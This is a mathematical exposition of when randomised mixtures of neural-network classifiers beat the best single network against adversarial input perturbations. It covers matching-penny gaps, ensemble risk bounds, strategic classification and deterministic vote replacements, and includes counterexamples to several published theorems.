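The proposition covers every class of ReLU networks with fixed depth and width, but it allows the values to be equal. The inequalities are strict only in the matrix, which is an abstract game with two rows. Gao, Liu and Yu do not give a network class, data set and budget that produce those four numbers, or any others with a gap. They close by remarking that mixtures provably have more power, but that would require the strict inequalities to hold for the network classes that the proposition covers.

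A mixture's advantage over its two component networks can disappear when the defender can choose any network in the class. In the earlier example with points at −1, 0 and 1, a constant classifier did better than the mixture of f₁ and f₂. Every class of networks with fixed depth and width contains a constant classifier, because setting all the weights to zero makes the output depend only on the biases of the last layer.

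Mixing helps the defender only if V_single exceeds V_mix. This is a stronger condition than the absence of a pure saddle point (a network and a fixed attack that are best responses to each other), which is equivalent to V_single exceeding V_fixed. For example, adding a third network to the matrix, with a loss of −1/3 under either attack, lowers V_single to −1/3, the same as V_mix, and leaves V_fixed at −1/2. The game still has no pure saddle point, but only the attacker needs to randomise, because the defender does as well with network 3 alone as with the best mixture.

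A mixture therefore has a strict advantage exactly when there is no equilibrium in which the defender uses a single network, even if the attacker randomises. If V_single equals V_mix, the best single network guarantees V_mix and forms such an equilibrium with the attacker's mixed strategy. Conversely, a network that belongs to such an equilibrium guarantees V_mix on its own.

Meunier and colleagues show that mixing never helps when the set of allowed weights is convex, as a box is, and the loss is convex in the weights. The defender can then replace any mixture with the single network whose weights are the average of its members' weights. By convexity, this network's loss under each attack is at most the members' average loss. Networks without hidden layers meet the condition on the loss when trained with cross-entropy, because their scores are linear in the weights.

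The convexity fails when networks have hidden layers. For example, on the input x = 1, a network that computes v·max(0, ux) outputs 1 if u = v = 1 and 0 if u = v = −1. A mixture that picks each with equal probability outputs 1/2 on average, but the network with averaged weights has u = v = 0 and outputs 0. A single network that computes the average of the members' outputs would generally have to be wider than the fixed size allows.

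The same obstacle arises in later work on a related form of training. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who alters the whole data distribution. The attacker is limited in the average distance moved, rather than the distance for each picture, and gets some extra freedom to reflect the error from training on a finite sample. Liu, Wang and colleagues, who include Gao, another author of the 2022 paper along with Liu, prove that a best single network exists against this attacker if the set of weights is compact and the loss satisfies mild continuity and growth conditions. Their proof that the order of play makes no difference in pure strategies also requires the loss to be convex in the weights. Mixing does not help under that condition, but networks with hidden layers generally don't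 meet it, so the theorem does not settle whether mixing helps them.

### Counting errors instead of loss

Adversarial risk counts errors, and the count jumps from 0 to 1 when an altered picture crosses the boundary between labels. This makes the payoff discontinuous, so Glicksberg's theorem does not apply.

The ordering V_fixed ≤ V_mix ≤ V_single still holds, because its proof does not rely on an equilibrium. A mixture may put all its probability on one network, so V_mix cannot exceed V_single. Whatever mixture the defender publishes, the attacker can respond with A\*, against which no network does better than V_fixed, so V_mix cannot be lower than V_fixed.

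When the loss is the number of errors, the theorem of Meunier and colleagues guarantees only approximate equilibria, so a best mixture may not exist. A best single network exists on a finite data set because the number of pictures an attacker can flip is a whole number between 0 and N.

Gao, Liu and Yu show that this best network is not unique, because small changes to its weights leave its robust accuracy on the data set unchanged, except in the case of coincidental ties. They used this freedom to raise accuracy on clean pictures in an experiment on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. After adversarial training, they retrained two small convolutional networks on clean pictures and let the weights change by at most 3%. The network with three hidden layers rose from 45.7% to 46.8% accuracy on clean pictures, and its robust accuracy stayed at 29.0%. The one with four hidden layers rose from 72.2%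 to 75.4%, and its robust accuracy stayed at 40.1%.

A strict gap in loss does not imply a gap in errors. The margin loss is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the right label, so it is negative whenever the network answers correctly. If we subtract 1 from every entry of the matrix with a = 1/2 and read the results as margin losses on one picture, mixing lowers the guaranteed loss from −1 to −4/3. But all four entries are negative, so both networks label the picture correctly under both attacks, and there are no errors for mixing to remove. A gap in error counts requires a condition on which members of the mixture a single change to the picture can fool together.

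### Margin loss and the most robust single network

Gao, Liu and Yu also claim, in their Theorem 4.4, that adversarial training with the margin loss gives a single network the highest robust accuracy of any network in the class. If this were true, training could in principle produce the strongest single network to compare a mixture with. Their proof is sound for the attacker's half of the problem but not for the defender's.

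Maximising the margin loss is the right goal for the attacker because the loss is zero or more exactly when the network answers wrongly or ties. The change that maximises it therefore fools the network if any allowed change can. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, prove essentially the same result and show that cross-entropy lacks this property. Suppose there are ten labels. One change leaves the right label barely ahead with a probability just above 10%, which gives a cross-entropy of about 2.3. Another gives the right label 49% and a wrong label 51%, which gives a cross-entropy of only 0.7. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first change, which doesn't fool the network, over the second, which does.

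The defender's half of the argument has an error in the last step of Lemma 4.3. The trained network is defined as the one with the lowest average margin loss under the worst attack, but the proof assumes it also makes the fewest errors under that attack, which nothing earlier justifies. The attacker can treat each picture separately, so needs only that a higher loss never turns an error back into a correct answer. The defender has to choose one set of weights for all the pictures, and the average loss can fall while the number of errors rises.

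Three points on a line are enough for a counterexample. The point 0 has the label −1, the points 0.8 and 1 have the label +1, and the budget is 0.1. The class contains all networks with one input, one hidden ReLU unit and two output scores, with every weight and bias between −1 and 1. Let g(x) be the score for +1 minus the score for −1. It has the form

$$g(x)=P\max(0,\,ux+c)+Q,$$

with u and c between −1 and 1, and P and Q between −2 and 2, since each is a difference of two numbers from the class's range. Compare network A, with g(x) = 2·max(0, x + 1) + 2, and network B, with g(x) = 2·max(0, x − 0.1) − 0.6.

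| Point and label | A worst altered input | Margin loss of A | Margin loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, label −1 | 0.1 | 4.2 | −0.6 |
| 0.8, label +1 | 0.7 | −5.4 | −0.6 |
| 1, label +1 | 0.9 | −5.8 | −1.0 |
| Average loss | | −2.33 | −0.73 |
| Robust accuracy | | 2/3 | 1 |

Network A has the lowest average margin loss in the class. Raising Q by some amount lowers the loss by that amount on each of the two +1 points and raises it by the same amount on the −1 point, so the average loss is lowest when Q is at its limit of 2. The hidden bias c goes to its limit for the same reason, and the largest positive values of P and u widen the margins further. The resulting network classifies every input as +1. Network B resists every allowed attack on all three points, but minimising the average margin loss selects A. The theorem is therefore false as a general statement about networks of fixed depth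 and width.

The problem is that pictures that are already safe can lower the defender's loss without limit. Robey and colleagues recommend that the attacker maximise the margin loss and the defender minimise an upper bound on the number of errors. The margin loss is not such a bound, because large negative values on some pictures can cancel errors on others. The hinge loss, which adds 1 to the margin loss and replaces negative results with zero, is an upper bound.

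In the example, network B has hinge losses of 0.4, 0.4 and 0, an average of about 0.27. Any network that the attacker can fool on even one of the three points has an average of at least 1/3, so the network with the lowest average hinge loss must resist all the attacks. In general, we know only that the error rate cannot exceed the loss that training reaches, and another network in the class may still make fewer errors.

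Gao, Yu and Liu repeat the claim about margin loss in *Mathematical Theory of Adversarial Deep Learning* (2023), a workshop summary of their results. The error also affects a trade-off result in the 2022 paper on adding a small multiple of the clean loss to the training objective. The proof shows that this addition cannot raise the clean loss or lower the adversarial loss, but the further claim that it cannot raise robust accuracy depends on the faulty theorem. The ordering of V_single, V_mix and V_fixed does not depend on that theorem.

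## When a mixture strictly beats the best single network

Mixing lowers the expected number of errors only if the attacker needs different perturbations to fool different members. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues made this condition exact for any class of classifiers, any data distribution and any number of labels, provided the attacker can't see which member is drawn.

### The matching-penny gap

Take an input x with the right label y, and a mixture μ over classifiers from some class. A member is vulnerable at x if some change within the budget makes it give a wrong label. A member that already mislabels x counts as vulnerable, because the attacker can leave x as it is. Two probabilities describe the situation at x:

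- μ_vul(x, y) is the probability of drawing a vulnerable member.
- μ_max(x, y) is the largest total probability of members that a single allowed change fools together.

The matching-penny gap is the difference between them:

$$\pi(x,y)=\mu_{\text{vul}}(x,y)-\mu_{\max}(x,y).$$

Suppose a mixture has three equally likely members, all vulnerable at x. One change fools the first two members, another fools the third, and no change fools all three. Then μ_vul is 1, μ_max is 2/3 and the gap is 1/3. If a single change fooled all three, the gap would be zero.

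The gap measures how much the defender gains at x by hiding the draw. An attacker who saw the draw would succeed with probability μ_vul, which averages over the data to the members' average adversarial risk. An attacker who does not see it succeeds with probability μ_max, which averages to the adversarial risk of the mixture. Writing R for adversarial risk and subtracting one average from the other gives

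$$R(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu}[R(h)]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[\pi(x,y)].$$

In the earlier example with points at −1, 0 and 1, the gap is 1/2 at 0, where half the data lies, and zero at −1 and 1. The average gap is therefore 1/4, which accounts for the fall in risk from 1 to 3/4.

A mixture beats every single classifier in the class by a definite margin when R(μ) is below the lowest risk that single classifiers can approach. By the identity, this happens exactly when

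$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[\pi(x,y)]\;>\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu}[R(h)]-\inf_{h}R(h).$$

The right-hand side is the members' average shortfall from the best classifier in the class. The expected gap has to exceed it because the defender loses accuracy whenever it draws a member worse than the best one. If one member is the best in the class and the other's risk is higher by δ, an equal mixture needs an expected gap above δ/2. If all members are optimal, there is no shortfall and any positive gap is enough. But if the same perturbations fool every member, the gap is zero and the mixture cannot beat the best classifier, even if all its members are optimal.

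For two labels, mixing cannot improve on the best single classifier when there is no limit on the classifiers' form. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude that any two optimal classifiers must then have a gap of zero on practically all inputs, since otherwise the condition implies that an equal mixture of the two would beat both.

### Four points and a straight boundary

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example in which a mixture of two linear classifiers beats every linear classifier. The data consists of four points in the plane. The attacker can move each by a distance of up to 1. One member, again called f₁, labels a point (a, b) as +1 when

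$$0.825\,a+0.565\,b+0.537>0.$$

Its mirror image, f₂, has −0.825 in place of 0.825.

| Point | Label | Share of data | f₁ | f₂ | Error of the equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | +1 | 1/2 | Robust | Robust | 0 |
| (−2.7, 1.1) | −1 | 1/6 | Robust | Wrong without an attack | 1/2 |
| (2.7, 1.1) | −1 | 1/6 | Wrong without an attack | Robust | 1/2 |
| (0, −2) | −1 | 1/6 | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | 1/2 |

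Each classifier fails on two of the lighter points, so each has a risk of 1/3. The mixture's risk is 3 × 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/4. All of the gain comes from the point (0, −2). The attacker can fool f₁ by moving this point about 0.6 up and to the right, or f₂ by moving it the same distance up and to the left. The nearest place where both classifiers output +1 is (0, −0.95), which is 1.05 away and just beyond the attacker's reach. The gap at (0, −2) is therefore 1/2, and since the point has weight 1/6, this lowers the risk by 1/12.

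No single linear classifier has a risk below 1/3. One that the attacker can fool at (0, 1) already has a risk of at least 1/2. One that is robust at (0, 1) can be robust at only one of the other three points:

- It cannot be robust at both (−2.7, 1.1) and (2.7, 1.1). A straight boundary with both points on its −1 side also has their midpoint (0, 1.1) there, and this is only 0.1 from (0, 1).
- It cannot be robust at (0, −2) and one of the side points. The boundary would have to stay more than 1 away from all three points. Its direction would then be a vector of length 1 with one component above 0.66 and the other above 0.76 in size, but any such vector is longer than 1.

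The class includes the constant classifiers, but they have a risk of 1/2 here.

A linear classifier is a network without hidden layers, so this example shows a strict advantage for mixtures within a class of fixed-size networks. Gao, Liu and Yu's proposition did not establish this. The result also holds for ReLU networks of any depth with one unit in each hidden layer. Each layer of such a network passes on a single number, which either never falls or never rises as the weighted sum of the inputs increases. The boundary is therefore still straight, and the best risks are unchanged. Practical networks are far wider and can have boundaries that bend, so the example does not settle the question for them.

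The mixture's advantage also depends on measuring risk by counting errors. Meunier and colleagues' convexity result shows that mixing linear classifiers cannot improve worst-case cross-entropy. Averaging f₁ and f₂ gives a classifier with a horizontal boundary at height −0.95. It is robust at (0, 1) and (0, −2) but mislabels both side points, so its risk is 1/3. Under attack, the averaged network's cross-entropy is no higher than the mixture's, but it makes more errors.

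### A perfect mixture and a useless one

The best single classifier's adversarial risk can exceed the mixture's by as much as 1. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues consider a single data point at the origin and all linear classifiers that classify it correctly and whose boundary lies at distance exactly ε from it. The attacker can fool any one of them, but only by moving the point to where that classifier's boundary touches the circle of radius ε. Each classifier therefore has a risk of 1. If the defender draws the direction of the boundary uniformly at random, any one move fools at most one of infinitely many classifiers. The defender draws that classifier with probability zero, so the mixture's risk is 0.

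The mixture's advantage does not depend entirely on the boundary lying exactly at the limit of the attacker's reach. In two dimensions, a single move by an attacker with a budget of 1.1ε can fool every classifier whose boundary direction is within about 25 degrees of that move. These are 14% of the classifiers, so the mixture's risk is 0.14, while each member's is still 1.

The example depends much more on which classifiers the class leaves out. Every fixed-size class of networks contains a constant classifier that always gives the point's label, and this classifier has a risk of 0. So does a linear classifier whose boundary is slightly further from the point. The example therefore proves that bad classifiers can form a perfect mixture, but not that a mixture can beat the best network of a given size.

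Classifiers with parallel boundaries are at the other extreme. Suppose that classifier h_r labels the points between −r and r as 1 and all other points as 0. If the attacker can move a point with label 0 into a narrow interval, the same move puts it inside every wider interval. If the attacker can move a point with label 1 out of a wide interval, the same move takes it out of every narrower one. One move therefore fools all the vulnerable members, and the gap is zero everywhere.

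The argument holds whenever the regions are nested, whatever their shape. For example, copies of a two-label network that differ only in the bias of the output layer have nested regions, because raising the bias in favour of one label enlarges that label's region. A mixture of these copies can therefore never beat the best of them.

### Bounds for a finite number of members

Dbouk and Shanbhag work out how far randomised ensembles can lower the risk. For two members with risks r₁ ≤ r₂, let q be the share of inputs at which the attacker can fool either member but not both with the same change. If the defender draws the better member with probability α, where α is at least 1/2, the gap at each of these inputs is 1 − α. The identity then gives

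$$R=r_1+(1-\alpha)\,(r_2-r_1-q).$$

If q is larger than r₂ − r₁, the risk falls as the weaker member gets more weight, until the weights are equal. Beyond that point, the attacker would target the weaker member and the risk would rise. The best mixture therefore has equal weights and a risk of (r₁ + r₂ − q)/2. If q is not larger than r₂ − r₁, using the better member alone is optimal. A mixture with uneven weights is never the only optimum.

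This contradicts an earlier experiment by Pinot and colleagues, who reported that weights of 0.9 and 0.1 were the unique optimum for a pair of networks they trained. Dbouk and Shanbhag take the mismatch as further evidence that this defence does not work.

Since q cannot exceed r₁, the risk of a mixture of two is at least r₂/2 or r₁, whichever is lower. A second member whose risk is more than twice that of the first therefore cannot help. Suppose the first member is an adversarially trained network with a risk of 0.58 and the second is an ordinary network that the attacker can always fool. Even if no single change fooled both, the mixture's risk would be 0.50.

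With three members, the defender has to compare only ten sets of weights:

- each member alone;
- each pair with equal weights;
- all three with equal weights;
- one member with weight 1/2 and the other two with 1/4 each.

In the following example, the best mixture of three networks gives them unequal weights. On half the inputs, one change fools members 2 and 3, and a different change fools member 1. On the other half, member 1 is robust, while members 2 and 3 are vulnerable to different changes. With weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the attacker succeeds half the time on the first half of the inputs and a quarter of the time on the second, so the mixture's risk is 3/8. Member 1 alone has a risk of 1/2. Including members 2 and 3 therefore lowers the risk, even though the attacker can fool each of them on every input.

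For M members with risks r₁ ≤ … ≤ r_M, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that every choice of weights gives a risk between two limits:

$$\min_{k}\frac{r_k}{k}\;\le\;R\;\le\;r_M.$$

A mixture reaches the lower limit if no single change to an input fools two members and the worse members are vulnerable on every input where a better member is. The defender then draws uniformly from the best k members. At least one of them is vulnerable on a share r_k of the inputs, and the attacker succeeds there with probability 1/k, so the mixture's risk is r_k/k. The members' risks alone can't give tighter limits. Adding the next best member lowers the mixture's risk only if that member's own risk is less than (1 + 1/k) times r_k. This factor shrinks as k grows, so later members have to be closer in quality to the earlier ones.

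The upper limit means that a mixture is never worse than its worst member, but an ensemble that averages its members' outputs can be. Dbouk and Shanbhag construct two linear classifiers and two data points such that each classifier is robust at one point and badly wrong at the other. The averaged classifier is wrong at both points because the large errors outweigh the narrowly correct answers.

### Transfer between trained networks

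The lower limit is far from what trained networks achieve, because adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another. For ordinarily trained networks, a single perturbation can fool nearly all members at once. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) reproduces results for five image-recognition networks from Liu and colleagues (2016). They optimised each perturbation against four of the networks and tested it on all five. Accuracy fell to 0% on the four and to between 0% and 6% on the fifth, so a mixture of these networks would have had almost no gap. However, the perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 17 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, whereas a budget of 8/255 allows at most 8.

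Adversarial examples transfer less well to adversarially trained networks. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) compared several attacks, and the best one that did not use the target network fooled one such network only 19.0% of the time. Even so, an ordinary network is a poor choice to mix with a robust one, because the ordinary network's own risk is too high. A useful mixture needs several robust networks that are vulnerable to different changes to the input.

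The gap for such networks can be calculated from Dbouk and Shanbhag's measurements on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They adversarially trained the members of some ensembles independently, from different random starting weights. They trained the other ensembles with BARRE, an algorithm that trains each new member against attacks on the whole mixture. The ResNet-20 and MobileNetV1 ensembles have five members and the ResNet-18 ensembles have four, all weighted equally. The table gives robust accuracies in per cent, and its last three columns are in percentage points.

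| Network and training | Average member | Mixture | Expected gap | Shortfall from best member | Gain over best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, independent | 42.08 | 45.77 | 3.69 | 0.17 | 3.52 |
| ResNet-20, BARRE | 39.82 | 47.35 | 7.53 | 2.17 | 5.36 |
| MobileNetV1, independent | 46.38 | 49.57 | 3.19 | 0.36 | 2.83 |
| MobileNetV1, BARRE | 42.28 | 49.91 | 7.63 | 3.94 | 3.69 |
| ResNet-18, independent | 48.62 | 51.43 | 2.81 | 0.21 | 2.60 |
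| ResNet-18, BARRE | 46.04 | 52.13 | 6.09 | 2.68 | 3.41 |

When networks differ only in their starting weights, hiding the draw from the attacker helps little. For the five independently trained ResNet-20 networks, attacks succeed 57.9% of the time when the attacker sees the draw and 54.2% when the attacker does not, so hiding it prevents only about one in sixteen successful attacks. Based on the members' risks alone, the lower limit would allow a mixture of these networks to have a risk of 11.6%. Their errors on clean images rule that out but would still allow a robust accuracy of almost 74%.

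BARRE roughly doubles the gap, but its members are individually weaker. With MobileNetV1, the gap grows by 4.4 points and the shortfall by 3.6, so most of the extra diversity only offsets the members' weakness.

These gaps are estimates, and a weak attack on the mixture makes them too large. The averaged-loss attack applies PGD to the mixture's expected loss. Against the independently trained ResNet-20 ensemble, it leaves a robust accuracy of 49.3% and an apparent gap of 7.2 points. The table uses a stronger attack designed for mixtures, which roughly halves that gap but may not be the strongest possible. *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (Gnecco-Heredia, 2023) finds that no attack available at the time had both of two properties that an attack on a mixture should have.

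The last column compares the mixture with its own best member, whereas the theoretical condition uses the best network in the class. Nobody knows how robust the best possible ResNet-20 is. If its robust accuracy on this task were 48%, for example, it would beat both ResNet-20 mixtures in the table. The measurements show that mixing improves on the networks that current training finds, but they do not prove that the best mixture beats the best single network of the same size.

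Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) also tried to reduce transfer directly, by training the members of an ensemble to be diverse. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, they found that adversarial examples transferred much less between the members on CIFAR-10. Dbouk and Shanbhag list this method among the diversity defences that later proved weak against stronger attacks.

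The gap can be small even when measured transfer is low. A transfer test usually takes a perturbation made for one member and tries it on another, but the gap depends on whether any allowed perturbation fools both, even one that is not the best against either. In the four-point example, if the budget rises from 1 to 1.06, the most direct attack on f₁ at (0, −2) still does not fool f₂, and the most direct attack on f₂ does not fool f₁. A transfer test would therefore show no transfer at that point. But moving the point straight up by 1.06 fools both, so the gap disappears and the mixture's risk rises to 1/3, the same as the best single classifier's.

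*Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tracks the adversarial examples that fool both members of two-network ensembles on CIFAR-10, and concludes that lowering transfer between members is not enough to make an ensemble robust. The identity implies that low transfer helps a mixture only to the extent that its members remain robust on their own.

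### People who game their inputs

Similar conditions appear in research on strategic classification, where the inputs describe people who want a favourable decision, such as a loan or a university place. The decision-maker publishes a classifier, and applicants change their features if the benefit of acceptance outweighs the cost of the change. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, let the decision-maker publish a mixture and draw a new member for each applicant. Their Theorem 1 states that the best mixture strictly beats the best single classifier under two conditions:

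- The best single classifier has a risk above zero.
- At least two classifiers tie for the best, and the applicants' best responses to one are never best responses to the other.

This resembles Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' condition when all members are optimal and the gap is positive. Their condition also allows members that are slightly worse than the best.

However, Geary and Gouk's theorem is false as stated. Its proof assumes that the applicants' best response is always the worst case for the decision-maker. An attacker who alters pictures always wants an error, but a qualified applicant whom the classifier would wrongly reject corrects an error by adapting to the classifier.

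Suppose a bank can either accept everyone who holds certificate A or accept everyone who holds certificate B. Each certificate costs an applicant 60% of what the loan is worth to them. Half the applicants are unreliable and already hold both certificates, while the other half are reliable and hold neither. Under either rule, the reliable applicants buy the certificate they need, and the bank errs only by accepting the unreliable half, so its risk is 1/2. The two rules tie and the reliable applicants respond to them differently, so both conditions hold. If the bank flips a coin between the rules, one certificate gives only a 50% chance of a loan, and both together cost 120% of the loan's value. The reliable applicants therefore buy neither, the bank rejects them, and its risk rises to 1. With uneven odds, the bank still rejects at least some reliable applicants, so no mixture does better than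 a single rule.

If the reliable applicants are instead the ones who already hold both certificates, the coin flip reduces the risk from 1/2 to 0, because the unreliable applicants no longer find it worthwhile to buy a certificate. An attacker with a budget but no costs would not be deterred and would still succeed half the time.

Geary and Gouk expect tied classifiers to exist where features are redundant, because different classifiers can then rely on different features, and changing both sets takes an applicant more effort. This reasoning does not carry over to images with an ℓ∞ budget, which lets an attacker change every pixel by the full amount. If two networks relied on separate sets of pixels, the attacker could combine the perturbations that fool each one and so fool both. With an ℓ2 budget, the two perturbations would have to share one limit on total length, so a mixture could still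 beat the best single network.

Randomising can help much more while the decision-maker is still learning which classifier is right. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (2024) describes a case in which applicants arrive one at a time and one of Δ candidate classifiers is correct. Any deterministic learner can be forced to make at least Δ − 1 mistakes, while a learner that draws at random from the candidates not yet ruled out makes at most log Δ on average. With 1,000 candidates, that is at least 999 mistakes against fewer than 10 on average. The advantage can be smaller. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) constructs cases with n candidates in which every randomised learner makes on the order of min(n, √T) mistakes over T rounds.

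## Replacing a mixture with one larger deterministic network

For classification with two labels, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that every mixture has a deterministic replacement that is at least as robust. The replacement runs the mixture's members and combines their answers, so it is usually larger than any of them. An operator who can run the larger network has no need to randomise. The case for mixtures therefore depends on the size limit and the resources needed to exceed it.

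### The threshold theorem

Let q(x) be the probability that a mixture μ answers +1 on input x. For any threshold α between 0 and 1, let T_α be the deterministic classifier that answers +1 when q(x) is above α and −1 otherwise. The theorem relates the adversarial risk R of the mixture to the risks of these threshold classifiers:

$$R(\mu)=\int_0^1 R(T_\alpha)\,d\alpha\;\ge\;\inf_\alpha R(T_\alpha).$$

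The mixture's risk is the average of the threshold classifiers' risks, so at least one of these classifiers has a risk no higher than the mixture's.

The proof uses the layer-cake identity, which says that a number q between 0 and 1 equals the share of thresholds below it:

$$q=\int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\{q>\alpha\}\,d\alpha.$$

If an input has the label −1, the attacker moves it to the allowed point where q is highest, and the mixture errs with probability q_max. The same move fools every threshold classifier with α below q_max, and no allowed move fools the others, so the attacker can fool a share q_max of the classifiers. If the label is +1, the attacker moves the input to the allowed point where q is lowest, and the mixture errs with probability 1 − q_min. The attacker can then fool the classifiers with α at or above q_min, which make up a share 1 − q_min. At every input, the mixture's error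 probability under attack equals the share of threshold classifiers the attacker can fool, so their averages over the data are also equal.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues state the first relation as an inequality, with equality if q is continuous or takes finitely many values. Equality holds more widely, because a supremum or infimum that q approaches but never reaches affects only one threshold per input, which does not change the integral.

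The result also follows from the matching-penny gap. Drawing α uniformly and classifying with T_α gives +1 with probability q(x), as in the original mixture. The threshold classifiers' +1 regions are nested, so this new mixture has a gap of zero everywhere, and its risk is the average of its members' risks.

The theorem also applies when the defender can use a classifier of any form. *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2023) shows that if a random classifier for two labels has the lowest possible adversarial risk, thresholding it at almost any level gives a deterministic classifier with the same risk. No thresholded classifier can have a risk below this minimum, and their average risk equals it, so almost none can have a higher risk.

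### Two linear members

If a mixture draws one of two members with equal odds, q(x) can only be 0, 1/2 or 1. A threshold below 1/2 gives a classifier that answers +1 when at least one member does, so its +1 region is the union of the members' regions. A threshold of 1/2 or more requires both members to answer +1, which gives the intersection. Therefore

$$R(\mu)=\tfrac12 R(\text{union})+\tfrac12 R(\text{intersection}).$$

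In the four-point example, the equal mixture of the linear classifiers f₁ and f₂ had a risk of 1/4, while no single linear classifier could get below 1/3. The union mislabels both side points, and the attacker can fool it at (0, −2), so its risk is 1/2. The intersection, which is the deterministic replacement here, resists every allowed attack on all four points, so its risk is 0. These two risks average to 1/4, the mixture's risk, as the theorem requires.

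The intersection is a wedge that opens upwards from a corner at (0, −0.95). A linear classifier has a straight boundary and cannot produce a wedge, but one hidden layer with two ReLU units is enough for this data. Write s₁ and s₂ for the members' scores, which are positive where they answer +1, and let the network answer +1 when

$$\max(0,\,0.1-s_1)+\max(0,\,0.1-s_2)<0.1.$$

This region is the wedge with its tip cut off. It lies inside the intersection, so the attacker cannot push any of the three −1 points into it. At the +1 point, (0, 1), both scores stay above 0.1 under every allowed change, so both terms are zero and the answer is always right.

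Adding a second hidden unit lowers the best possible risk from 1/3 to 0, whereas randomising between two one-unit networks lowers it only to 1/4.

### Weighted votes

With more members, T_α becomes a weighted vote that outputs +1 when the members that output +1 have a total probability above α. For M members, this total can take at most 2^M values, so there are at most 2^M different votes to consider. With equal weights there are only M, one for each rule of the form "output +1 if at least k members do".

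The theorem does not determine which vote is best, and a majority vote can be worse than the mixture. Suppose a mixture has three equally likely members. On 60% of the inputs, split evenly between the two labels, the attacker can fool two members with one change but never all three. On the other 40%, every member is robust.

| Classifier | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|
| Mixture | 0.4 |
| +1 if at least one member answers +1 | 0.3 |
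| +1 if at least two members answer +1 | 0.6 |
| +1 if all three members answer +1 | 0.3 |

The majority vote fails whenever the attacker fools two members, so the attacker can make it misclassify every vulnerable input. Requiring all members to agree before outputting +1 protects all the −1 inputs but leaves the vulnerable +1 inputs open to attack. The average risk of the three voting rules is 0.4, the same as the mixture's risk.

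An operator therefore has to compare thresholds, for instance by attacking the vote at each threshold on held-out data. Ordinary PGD works poorly here because a vote over hard labels changes only when some member's label changes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attack has to use the members' scores instead.

### Width, depth and parameters

M networks of width W, run side by side on the same input, form one network of width MW. Its first weight matrix stacks the members' first matrices. In later layers, each member's matrix occupies its own block, and all weights between members are zero.

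Counting hard labels takes an additional layer. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, while a hard label jumps from 0 to 1 as the score difference g between the labels crosses zero. A steep ramp made of two ReLU units can stand in for the jump:

$$r(g)=\max\!\big(0,\tfrac{g}{\tau}\big)-\max\!\big(0,\tfrac{g}{\tau}-1\big).$$

The ramp is 0 for negative g, rises to 1 at g = τ and stays there. The output layer sums the ramps, weighted by the members' probabilities, and compares the total with α. The replacement network has one more hidden layer than each member and, if W is at least 2, a width of MW.

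The ramp causes no loss of robustness on a finite data set if τ is small enough. The ramp never exceeds the hard label, so the network outputs +1 only where the vote does, and the −1 inputs are at least as robust as under the vote. As τ shrinks, the network's +1 region grows towards that of the vote. For each +1 input on which the vote is robust, this region includes every allowed change to the input once τ is below some positive value. But a small τ requires large weights, so a class of networks with a tight bound on its weights may need more layers to make the ramp steep enough.

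Extra depth can replace most of the extra width. A network can evaluate the M members, each of width W, one after another if it also carries the d input values and a running total of the vote through every layer. Pixel values and the total are never negative, so ReLU units pass them on unchanged. This network is about W + d + 1 units wide and about M times as deep as one member. For CIFAR-10 images, d is 3,072, so this saves width only when MW is larger than that.

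The replacement also needs fewer parameters than its width suggests. A fully connected layer of width MW can have M²W² weights, but the side-by-side network uses only MW² of them. A dense network with as many weights as the whole ensemble has a width of about W√M, so four networks of width 100 take about as much storage as one dense network of width 200.

### Averaging the scores

For a training loss such as cross-entropy, averaging the members' scores is at least as good as drawing one member. This follows from Jensen's inequality: a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values. Write z_i(x′) for the scores that member i gives to an altered input x′. If the loss is convex in the scores, then for every x′

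$$L\Big(\sum_i p_i z_i(x'),\,y\Big)\;\le\;\sum_i p_i\,L\big(z_i(x'),\,y\big).$$

Because this holds at every point the attacker is allowed to choose, the averaged network's worst-case loss is no higher than the mixture's.

The condition concerns the scores, not the weights. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores whatever the network looks like, so hidden layers cause no difficulty here, although they ruled out averaging the members' weights. The averaging is linear and merges into the last layer, so the averaged network has width MW and the same depth as its members. Let V_single(W) be the lowest worst-case loss of a single network of width W, and V_mix(W, M) the lowest for mixtures of at most M such networks. Then

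$$V_{\text{single}}(MW)\;\le\;V_{\text{mix}}(W,M)\;\le\;V_{\text{single}}(W).$$

Randomising over M networks can never lower this loss by more than making a single network M times as wide would. This holds for any number of labels, but not for the error rate. In the four-point example, averaging f₁ and f₂ gave a risk of 1/3, while the mixture's risk was 1/4. To be sure of matching a mixture's error rate, the defender needs the vote and the right threshold.

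### Classes that already contain the replacement

Randomising does not lower the risk if the best weighted vote already belongs to the class from which the members come. For two labels, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a simple sufficient condition. Suppose that, for any two classifiers in the class, some classifier in the class labels exactly the union of their +1 regions as +1, and some classifier does the same for the intersection. Then no randomised ensemble has a risk below the infimum over single classifiers in the class.

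The proof writes the vote as a combination of unions and intersections. A majority vote of three members with regions A, B and C, for example, answers +1 on

$$(A\cap B)\cup(A\cap C)\cup(B\cap C).$$

Any weighted vote has the same form, with one intersection for each group of members whose combined weight exceeds the threshold. The formula needs no complements because the weights are never negative, so changing a member's vote from −1 to +1 cannot change the result from +1 to −1.

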